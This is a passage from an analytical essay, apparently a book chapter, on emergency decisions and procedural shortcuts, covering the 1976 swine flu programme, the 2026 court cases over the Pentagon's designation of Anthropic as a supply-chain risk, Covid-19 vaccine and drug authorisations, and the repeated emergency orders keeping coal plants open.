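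### Fort Dix

The president consulted the country's leading experts about the American swine flu programme of 1976, and they agreed. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, later studied the decision for the government. Most of what follows comes from their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

In January and February 1976, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. Fineberg told WNYC Studios that one of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus, which experts thought was of the same type that had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against the virus.

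Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected several hundred recruits, so it could clearly pass between people. But only one soldier had died, and investigators found no spread outside the base. Many specialists also believed that flu pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years. The last two had begun in 1957 and 1968, so a new one seemed nearly due. Those two dates are very little evidence for a cycle, but the theory and the memory of the 1918 pandemic reinforced each other.

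### How a possibility became a prediction

When Neustadt and Fineberg asked afterwards, the experts recalled privately putting the chance of a pandemic at about 2 to 20 per cent. Nobody had given those estimates to the officials who had to decide. In a March memorandum, David Sencer, the CDC's director, called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, presented that possibility as a forecast. He told the White House budget office that there was evidence of a major epidemic coming that autumn and that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans.

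The memorandum also put President Gerald Ford in a difficult position because it was an election year. If he refused, someone could leak it and show that he had ignored a warning about a pandemic like the one in 1918. On 24 March he met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two main polio vaccines. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone favoured vaccination. He then offered to hear doubts in private, and nobody came forward. That day he announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every person in the country.

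Ford did more than many leaders would have to invite disagreement. But the scientists had all seen the same thin evidence, and officials who supported the programme had helped to choose them. Their errors were highly correlated, so Ford learned little more from their show of hands than he had from Sencer's memorandum. He would have learned more by asking each of them to write down a probability beforehand.

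Officials had also combined the decision to produce the vaccine with the decision to give it to people. Production took months, so they had to order the vaccine by spring to have it by autumn, but they could have decided later whether to use it. At a meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the CDC's advisory committee, had asked at what point they should stop stockpiling vaccine and start vaccinating people. He got no clear answer, and Sencer's memorandum recommended both producing the vaccine and giving it to people.

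### Forty million vaccinations

The programme nearly stopped that summer over insurance. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, mainly because they feared the cost of lawsuits, including baseless ones, from tens of millions of recipients. Congress hesitated to take on the risk. In early August, news broke that an unknown illness was killing people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia in July. Laboratories ruled out swine flu within days, but the deaths had frightened Congress into acting. On 12 August Ford signed a law under which people claiming injury would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government could then recover money from negligent manufacturers.

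Vaccination began on 1 October, and Neustadt and Fineberg report that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine in under three months. The pandemic never came. In November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal nerve disorder, among recently vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 500 recent recipients developed the syndrome and about 30 of them died, though some of these cases would have happened anyway. Later research estimated that the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

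Almost everyone would have accepted the vaccine's risk in a pandemic, but it was intolerable without one. Halting vaccination did further damage. In an introduction to the published study, Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, describes having to decide within two weeks of taking office whether to release the withheld stocks of flu vaccine, some of which also protected older and sick people against another strain (Neustadt and Fineberg).

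### What was reasonable in 1976

Ordering the vaccine was a sound decision. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 2 per cent chance of a repeat meant 1,400 expected deaths. Nobody knew about the vaccine's link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, so it would be unfair to blame Ford for not predicting it.

Deciding in March to vaccinate everyone in the autumn is harder to defend, because officials were going to learn a great deal before October, especially from the southern hemisphere's winter, and they had no plan for using what they learned. Supporters did have a good argument against stockpiling the vaccine and waiting. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop, and flu could cross the country by air faster than clinics could open, so a stockpile might have been used too late.

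An invented example shows how much the absence of an outbreak could have mattered. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 per cent in March, and a real one had an 80 per cent chance of appearing somewhere by September, six months with no outbreak would have reduced the chance to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2 per cent. That might still have justified vaccinating the elderly or keeping teams ready, but it would have been a much weaker reason to vaccinate healthy children. Sabin came to favour stockpiling during the summer, but most officials kept to the original plan.

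Neustadt and Fineberg blamed several habits for this, including overconfidence in theories built on little evidence and experts' eagerness to make politicians do the right thing. Their chapter of *Reflections* starts from an official audit of the programme, which Congress received in June 1977. The auditors recommended that the department set points in advance for formally reconsidering any decision based on very limited scientific data. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to go further and ask at the start what evidence would change their minds, and by what date it would have to arrive. General Groves had no such test for the fear of a German bomb, which continued after the evidence for it had gone.

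This advice is easy to follow and would work under most of the views described so far. An official who believes in exceptional power can still write down what would end the emergency. The advice works less well when the danger would give no early sign. If an engineered virus or an unsafe AI system could appear without warning, six quiet months would be much weaker evidence against an emergency than they were with flu, which has to spread from person to person before it can kill many people.

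### The case for judicial deference

Nobody asked a court to decide whether swine flu was coming, and most judges would have refused to try. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think judges would be right to refuse. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which is mainly about terrorism, argues that judges should defer heavily to the government in an emergency.

Posner and Vermeule accept that officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their power, but they compare those failings with what judges would do instead. In normal times, judges have time and know enough about ordinary life to notice when a government is behaving unreasonably. In an emergency, the relevant facts are new and often secret, and delay can do great harm. They conclude that judges have less to contribute when their intervention does the most harm. They also doubt that fear makes official decisions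 systematically worse, since fear can sharpen attention, and judges get frightened too.

Stephen Holmes, another legal scholar, answered in 2009 with the example of a hospital emergency room. Doctors and nurses follow strict protocols there because they are in a hurry and know that people in a hurry make mistakes. Holmes also doubted that secrecy was an advantage, because it protects officials from people who could correct them. David Cole has argued that governments in a crisis tend to restrict the liberties of foreigners and minorities, so voters who lose nothing themselves are a poor check on government.

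The swine flu programme gives some support to Holmes. The government as a whole knew that a pandemic was unlikely, but the president did not, because the estimates changed before they reached him. An outsider with the right to ask for the numbers might have found this out without knowing anything about viruses. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that a court case would have taken until the next flu season. Their argument is strongest against judges who want to make their own forecast, and weaker against those who only ask whether officials followed the required steps and gave their real reasons.

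### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two American courts gave opposite answers to that question in 2026, in the dispute behind the Pentagon's February ultimatum to Anthropic. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, under a policy that prohibited some uses. In the autumn of 2025, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

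On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that this ban on contractors had no legal basis.

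According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each invoking a different statute. It had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713, a 2018 procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
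| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Main safeguard | Written findings, and an explanation to Congress of milder options | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an urgent case can postpone |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. |
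| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won on 25 September, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin compared the Pentagon's explanation with its evidence and its behaviour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memorandum as the government's entire rationale. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every model beforehand. The government did not rebut this evidence and stopped relying on Michael's claim.

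Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and broken the statute.

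In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority held that Anthropic had lost the work for refusing an essential contract term, and that this was not punishment for speech.

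CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority reached this result by reading "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and that Congress's own words contradict the ruling.

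The statutes are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what each statute covers. But the courts contradict each other on the Constitution, because Lin found retaliation and an unfair process, and the appeal court rejected both claims.

Deference made more sense for some of the Pentagon's judgments than for others. Officers know better than judges what happens if software refuses an instruction during a battle, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude works, and it refuted the most alarming claim in the memorandum. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. The government had already conceded in California, however, that Claude was no riskier in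 this respect than other AI models, so if being hard to understand were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it chose.

### Did urgency remove the right to notice?

Section 4713 normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and hear its response before deciding to exclude it. The agency's head may "temporarily delay" these steps if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards.

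Hegseth used the clause to exclude Anthropic at once. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the full determination arrived on 19 March, 16 days after it was dated. The company then asked the Pentagon to reconsider. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported in early June that the Pentagon had refused. The appeal court considered this prompt notice and a fair opportunity to object. Still, Anthropic could respond only to an official who had already announced that his decision was final.

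The case was probably not urgent in any ordinary sense. The two sides had been negotiating for months, and Hegseth had set the deadline himself. The Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude and expected Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Lin found no evidence of urgency, though she was considering it under the Constitution and not under this clause. She reasoned that the Pentagon controlled when it installed new models, so there was time to hold a hearing on fears about future versions.

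The government's best answer is that the country was at war. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeal court refused to suspend the exclusion during "an active military conflict". A department can also have good reason to stop new purchases immediately while it removes old software gradually. But the same judges considered the meaning of "urgent" a new and difficult question (D.C. Circuit), and it is hard to see what harm a week's notice would have done.

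The law also gives this power to every agency head, not just to Hegseth. If courts seldom question a finding of urgency, each additional official who can make one raises the risk of a wrong finding, as in the model of the unilateralist's curse. Requiring officials to hear the supplier first would reduce that risk, because the official with the highest estimate of the danger would have to hear the supplier's evidence.

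On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeal court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018. The request was still pending in November, which left the exclusion under Section 4713 in force even though Lin had set aside the designation under Section 3252.

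## Whether skipping procedure saves time and what it costs

Even when a danger is real and close, skipping a procedure helps only if the procedure was causing delay. The Covid-19 pandemic is a good test of this because governments facing the same virus tried different shortcuts within a few months of each other.

### How vaccine development took less than a year

According to *The research foundation for COVID-19 vaccine development*, the average vaccine used to take more than ten years to develop, and even the hurried effort to make one after the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak took five. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than one. Scientists had already done much of the work. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that they quickly chose the virus's spike protein as the target because of earlier research on SARS and MERS, two related diseases. On 13 January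 2020, days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received an injection 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments to speed up vaccines. Its chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, said the team had worked out which parts of the process "we can accelerate and those we shouldn't" (Simunaci, in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*). That claim can be checked against GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress that compared what six vaccine companies did with the usual sequence of steps.

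| Step | What companies did in 2020 | What they risked or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale manufacturing | Began during the trials | Money, if the vaccine failed |
| Trial phases | Began the final phase before the first had finished | Long-term results from the earliest volunteers |
| Reviewing data before the final phase | One company took three weeks instead of about six months | Time to reconsider the plan |
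| Animal safety studies | At least half began human trials before finishing some of them | Some early warning of harm |
| Finding the lowest effective dose | One company skipped this | The chance to stretch its supply |
| Small human trials before large ones | All six kept this step | Nothing |

The vaccine companies saved most of the time by doing steps simultaneously. They skipped few steps entirely, but one was the dose study. If a smaller dose would have worked, the same factories could have protected more people while vaccine was scarce.

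The largest risk was financial, because the government paid for production of five of the six candidates before anyone knew whether they worked. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Regulators also changed how they worked. British and European officials examined data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, and the FDA advised manufacturers throughout.

Money could not remove every delay. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million vaccine doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. GAO reports that one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally arrived within a week. Waiving the trials would not have made those supplies arrive any sooner.

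In the inequality set out earlier, Warp Speed raised o, the share of the loss that the lawful route could avert.

### What the trial could show

The Pfizer-BioNTech trial enrolled about 44,000 people in six countries. Half received two doses of vaccine 21 days apart, and half received a saline placebo. In its briefing for outside advisers, the FDA (2020) reported results for 36,621 participants with no sign of earlier infection. From a week after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent, compared with the minimum of 50 per cent the FDA had asked for.

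The agency also wanted half the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, two of its vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explained that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine usually begin within six weeks, and that two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last. Full approval generally requires at least six months of safety data, so the two-month standard already reduced checking, and they thought that any further cut could destroy the decision's scientific credibility.

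The rule made authorisation before the November 2020 presidential election unlikely. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) cites reports that the White House had blocked the stricter guidance. The FDA disclosed some of its advice in papers for a public meeting and issued the full guidance hours later.

Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation of their COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020. The FDA granted it on 11 December and gave full approval on 23 August 2021 (Craven, 2021, *FDA approves Comirnaty as first COVID vaccine*). By then about 12,000 vaccinated people had at least six months of follow-up, and the measured efficacy was 91 per cent.

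During those eight months, monitoring of the public also showed that the vaccine raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in boys aged 12 to 17 (FDA). A longer trial of the same size would probably have missed this. If a side effect does not appear among n people, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. The main safety analysis covered 18,801 vaccinated people, too few to rule out a harm that affected one in 7,000. Researchers would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a harm as rare as the paralysis linked to the 1976 swine flu vaccine.

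Early authorisation limited what researchers could learn. Once a vaccine is available, people in the placebo group want it too, and *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that vaccinating them makes a long-term blinded comparison impossible. The FDA had anticipated this and asked companies to plan for it. The loss of knowledge was worth accepting for a vaccine with 95 per cent efficacy, but it would have been much harder to justify for one whose benefit was still in doubt.

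### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA had used the same emergency law for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs. It allowed doctors to give drugs from the national stockpile to hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a trial. The FDA (2020) later described the evidence behind this decision. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China claimed improvement compared with an unspecified control group, and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients found less virus in those who took hydroxychloroquine.

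There was a case for the authorisation. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects from decades of use, many were already prescribing them for Covid-19, and very sick patients had few other options. The legal standard was only that the drugs "may be effective".

Three days earlier, British hospitals had begun testing hydroxychloroquine in the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported that 27.0 per cent of the 1,561 patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 per cent of the 3,155 given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, so the trial does not show that the drug killed people, but it makes a reduction in deaths of more than about 3 per cent very unlikely. Patients on the drug also stayed in hospital longer, typically 16 days rather than 13.

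The trial stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. FDA scientists had also reconsidered the laboratory results and concluded that the recommended doses were too low to stop the virus and that doses high enough to stop it would be toxic.

The proper test therefore took ten weeks, slightly less than the emergency authorisation lasted. The American authorisation got the drug to patients sooner, but the drug did not help them, and people learned little from its use because nobody had randomised it. On 16 June the RECOVERY team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A government that had relied on doctors' early impressions could easily have backed the wrong drug of the two.

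RECOVERY went from a draft plan to its first patient in nine days because its organisers kept the paperwork short and ethics committees and regulators dealt with it immediately. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* likewise argues that many small improvements in medical research, such as quicker ethics review, can together save a lot of time.

### Sputnik V

Russia skipped a much bigger step by approving a vaccine before its large trial had begun. On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that the country had registered Sputnik V, the first Covid-19 vaccine any government had approved for general use. Its developers had tested it on 76 people, with no placebo group.

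Sputnik V turned out to work. In February 2021 its developers reported in *The Lancet* that it was 91.6 per cent effective in a trial of about 22,000 people. Outside scientists led by Enrico Bucci found inconsistencies in the published numbers and complained that they could not see the underlying data. The developers denied that there was a serious problem. In an independent study in Hungary, which also used four other vaccines, Zoltán Vokó and colleagues estimated that Sputnik V was about 86 per cent effective against infection, similar to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The study compared people who had chosen or been offered different vaccines, so it is weaker evidence than a trial, but its results are hard to explain if Sputnik V did nothing.

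Russia approved the vaccine in August 2020, when nobody could have known that the result would be good, so the good result does not make the decision a good one. The early approval also saved very little time because Russia could not yet make enough of the vaccine. Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December, three days before Britain and nine days before the United States.

Many Russians were unwilling to take Sputnik V. In a survey of about 3,000 Russian doctors and other health workers, published days after the announcement, 52 per cent said they would not have the vaccine and about a quarter said they would. Common reasons for refusing were the speed of approval and the lack of data. By early 2021, after the *Lancet* results, the independent Levada Center found that 62 per cent of Russians were unwilling to have the vaccine, up from 58 per cent in December. Russians had other reasons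 to distrust their government, so the early approval cannot explain all of this. By June 2021 fewer than one Russian in five had received a first dose, although Russia had been the first country to approve a vaccine. In terms of the inequality, Russia accepted a large K, in lost trust, for almost no gain in speed.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed testing coronavirus vaccines by giving volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately exposing them to the virus (*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, 2020). Such a *human challenge trial* could replace the usual final phase of testing and, they argued, save many months. They accepted that volunteers might become severely ill or die, but thought that faster vaccines could save many more lives.

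The method is quick because nobody has to wait for infections to happen by themselves. In an ordinary trial,

time needed ≈ cases needed ÷ (number of people × rate at which they fall ill)

When a disease is spreading slowly, an ordinary vaccine trial can take years. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* describes the fear in 2020 that lockdowns would suppress the virus so well that ordinary trials would stall. It also notes that doctors in earlier typhoid challenge trials had an antibiotic to cure the volunteers, while no such treatment existed for Covid-19.

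Evans (2020) argued in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that the risk could be justified only by a real expectation, not a mere possibility, that the study would speed up a vaccine and that people would then receive it. This is a fair demand, and by the autumn of 2020 a challenge study was less likely to meet it. The virus was spreading widely, and the Pfizer-BioNTech trial had recorded 170 cases by mid-November.

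In October more than 100 scientists and others, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling for challenge trials in Britain, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*. The British government spent more than $45 million on the first study, which enrolled 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30. The first volunteer began on 6 March 2021, when more than 20 million people in Britain had already had a first dose of vaccine. Researchers put a small amount of virus into the volunteers' noses and kept them in quarantine for at least two weeks. Of the 34 whose results counted, 18 developed a sustained infection and none became seriously unwell (*Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*).

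Before researchers can test a vaccine in a challenge study, they have to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus, prepare secure wards and find a dose that infects people without making them very ill. This study did that groundwork but did not test a vaccine. Scientists also learned a good deal from it about the first days of an infection. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* calls the study the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic.

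Challenge trials can still save time in some cases. If governments had begun preparing for one in April 2020, they might have had an answer on efficacy by early autumn. But the FDA also wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, including older ones, which a few dozen volunteers in their twenties could not have supplied. A challenge trial could have removed the wait for infections but not the wait for side effects, so it might have saved weeks in 2020. It would save far more time in an outbreak too small or scattered for an ordinary trial.

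### Waiting time or a safety check

These cases suggest judging any proposed shortcut by what people would be doing during the time it removes. If a factory is idle until a result arrives, or an application is lying unread, the delay produces no information, and more money or staff can often remove it without an exception to any rule. If researchers are watching volunteers for side effects, a shortcut loses what they would have learned in that time.

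Money can speed up part of a safety check too. Doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait for 170 cases, but it does not shorten the two months of follow-up. Only delays that money cannot shorten force a choice between speed and knowledge. The FDA accepted two months of follow-up instead of six for the vaccine, with reasons and a plan to keep collecting data. Russia approved Sputnik V without waiting for either the cases or the follow-up, although its real constraint was production.

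Some delays are a mixture of the two, like the wait for certification that stopped Helen Chu's coronavirus tests in Seattle.

Spending too much usually costs less than spending too little. Early in 2021, the economist Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated that extra vaccine manufacturing capacity was worth roughly $600 to $1,000 per course to the world, while governments were paying $6 to $40 per course. On those figures, even the $13 billion that Operation Warp Speed had committed was probably too little.

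### Was the lawful route still too slow?

Advocates of moving faster could object that this process left people unprotected for most of a year. The Moderna vaccine that Americans received in December 2020 used the design its developers had settled on in January. By the end of November, Covid-19 had killed about 1.5 million people worldwide.

In 2024, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues used a model to estimate that Covid-19 vaccines would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths if they had been available 100 days after scientists shared the virus's genome. This is the largest published estimate of what faster vaccines could have achieved. They assumed that an effective vaccine was ready by late April 2020 and that countries could make and distribute it much as they later did. Earlier vaccines would have saved fewer lives than this if people had relaxed their precautions sooner in response.

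The estimate also benefits from hindsight. In April 2020 Moderna had only just begun injecting its first few dozen volunteers, and nobody could tell which candidates would succeed. CureVac, a German company, also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, and in 2021 its large trial found an efficacy of only 48 per cent. A government that had chosen that vaccine in April 2020 might have committed its factories to a product that would have failed the FDA's test, and lost its citizens' trust. The 100-day target comes from a plan to have prototype vaccines, trial networks and factories ready before the next outbreak, mainly to make the lawful route faster rather than to skip it.

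The argument that skipping procedure saves time is harder to dismiss when the saving is measured in weeks. The FDA took three weeks to decide on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine application, partly to reanalyse the data and partly to prepare for a public meeting of about two dozen independent experts. Ahmed (2020) wrote that no other regulator matched the transparency of the livestreamed debate, but that the outcome was not seriously in doubt. Britain had authorised the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States.

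As a rough calculation, suppose 4,000 residents of American nursing homes were dying of Covid-19 each week, which is in line with that winter's toll, and the vaccine would have prevented 90 per cent of those deaths. Vaccinating all residents three weeks earlier would have saved about 3 × 4,000 × 0.9, or nearly 11,000 lives. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that enough doses and vaccination teams were ready in November. Still, even a tenth of that number would be many deaths to accept for the sake of a meeting whose result most people expected.

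The public debate may have built some trust, which Russia lacked, though nobody has measured how much. The FDA could also have held the meeting sooner. The emergency law did not require a three-week wait, and larger teams of reviewers could have finished earlier. By the test above, more staff and better planning could have removed much of this delay.

Alison Galvani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that American vaccinations had prevented about 279,000 deaths by the end of that June, and that about 121,000 more people would have died if the daily rate of vaccination had been half as high. Like the other estimates, these depend on a model of how the virus would have spread, but they suggest that using clinics, staff and supplies to vaccinate people faster could save roughly as many lives as authorising a vaccine earlier.

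When doses are scarce, a government can also use a promising vaccine and test it at the same time. During the Ebola epidemic in Guinea in 2015, researchers traced the contacts of each new patient and randomly assigned each group of contacts to be vaccinated at once or 21 days later. From the tenth day onward, nobody in the groups vaccinated at once developed Ebola, while 16 people in the delayed groups did. The researchers then offered the vaccine to every new group immediately.

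## Whether exceptional measures end

A shortcut can save lives in a crisis and still do harm later if officials keep using it after the danger has passed. The economic historian Robert Higgs thought they usually do. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government took on new powers in both world wars and the Great Depression and gave up many of them afterwards. But he argued that each time it kept enough to end up larger than it would have been without the crisis, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

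### Why powers might stay

Higgs gave several reasons why emergency measures can outlast a crisis. A crisis agency hires people whose jobs depend on it, and firms lobby to keep measures that benefit them. Courts that approve a measure in a hurry set a precedent. He thought the most important reason was that people's expectations change. Once they have seen a government run the railways or set prices, they no longer find the idea shocking.

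Some emergency measures stay in daily use after the emergency ends. American employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do. Congress made wartime atomic secrecy permanent in 1946. Other powers go unused until a later emergency. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war with Germany, and in March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country.

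A test of the ratchet thesis should compare a government's size after a crisis with the size it would have reached without the crisis, rather than its size before. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and normally adds 20 a year. A crisis doubles its staff to 2,000, but ten years after the crisis began it has 1,300. Without the crisis it would have had 1,200, so the ratchet accounts for only 100 of the 300 added staff.

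Higgs's argument would be weaker if emergency powers usually returned to their pre-crisis trend, as American rationing and most price controls did within about two years of 1945. It would also be weaker if governments grew just as fast in quiet times, because crises would then explain little of that growth. Higgs never claimed that every emergency power lasts, so no single measure can settle whether he is right.

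### Emergencies across countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that about nine in ten constitutions contain rules for emergencies, and that at least 137 countries were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. In a study of 79 countries, they found that terrorist attacks made governments more likely to declare an emergency, and that repression generally increased after they did. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. In their work on natural disasters, they found that basic rights suffered more where a government could easily declare an emergency.

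These results fit Higgs's account, but they don't measure the ratchet directly. They cover how often governments declare emergencies and what happens to rights, not how long the emergency powers last. A government that already wants to repress its opponents may also be quicker to declare an emergency, so the declaration need not be the cause of the repression.

About 50 national emergencies were in force in the United States in early 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. The emergency that President George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of September 2001 was also still in force. Most of the others support economic sanctions, which a president may have good reason to keep while the foreign government behaves as before. Presidents often renew emergencies,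 but about 40 have ended.

### Seven orders for one power plant

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, and five weeks later the Senate voted 52–47 against ending it. The Energy Department has used a separate law to keep old power plants open, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order plants to run in an emergency. In 2015 Congress limited these orders to 90 days, according to the Niskanen Center, but the department can renew them.

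The owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, from August 2026, was the sixth order in the series. A seventh order, the sixth renewal so far, followed on 13 November, and Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026) gives its end date as 12 February 2027.

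The department's case has some merit. The regional grid operator, MISO, declared an energy emergency during a winter storm in January 2026, and officials say the plant ran every day of that storm. New data centres are raising demand while older plants close. A retired coal plant is hard to restart because its workers leave and its permits and contracts lapse, so an order issued only after a blackout would come too late.

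But this evidence describes a shortage lasting years. In the August order, Wright found that emergency conditions continued "both in the near and long term". He cited an industry assessment of high risk over the next five years, and noted that plants in MISO's new fast-track process were at least three years from operating. He concluded that a plant like Campbell must keep running "so long as the Secretary determines a shortage exists". On that reasoning, he could renew the order every 90 days into the 2030s. By contrast, an order issued under the same law for a heatwave in the Carolinas in June 2025 expired the next day.

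From January to May 2026, the plant generated about 28 per cent of what it could have produced at full capacity. That doesn't show that the region would have run short of electricity without it, since other plants might have supplied the same amount, and the owner had already bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant.

The department has treated other plants the same way. Utility Dive reported in mid-2026 that the department had never before ordered generating units to run past their retirement dates, and that it had reissued every such order before the original expired. In Indiana, the owner of the Culley plant asked officials not to renew its order, and the Schahfer plant went offline for repairs in February 2026 and was unlikely to run before autumn, according to Canary Media. The department renewed the orders for both plants in September.

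Estimates of the cost differ. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, told a court in May 2026 that the net cost so far was $43 million (Inside Climate News). Earthjustice, a law group that represents opponents of the orders, cited company filings for a figure of $248 million by June (*Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants*, 2026). By November, Consumers Energy said it had spent more than $300 million (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Subtracting the plant's electricity sales might explain part of the gap. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, keeps a running total for all the plants, which exceeds $600 million (Daly 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). It also found that most owners had asked permission to pass the cost on to customers (Sierra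 Club 2026).

### Slower than the renewals

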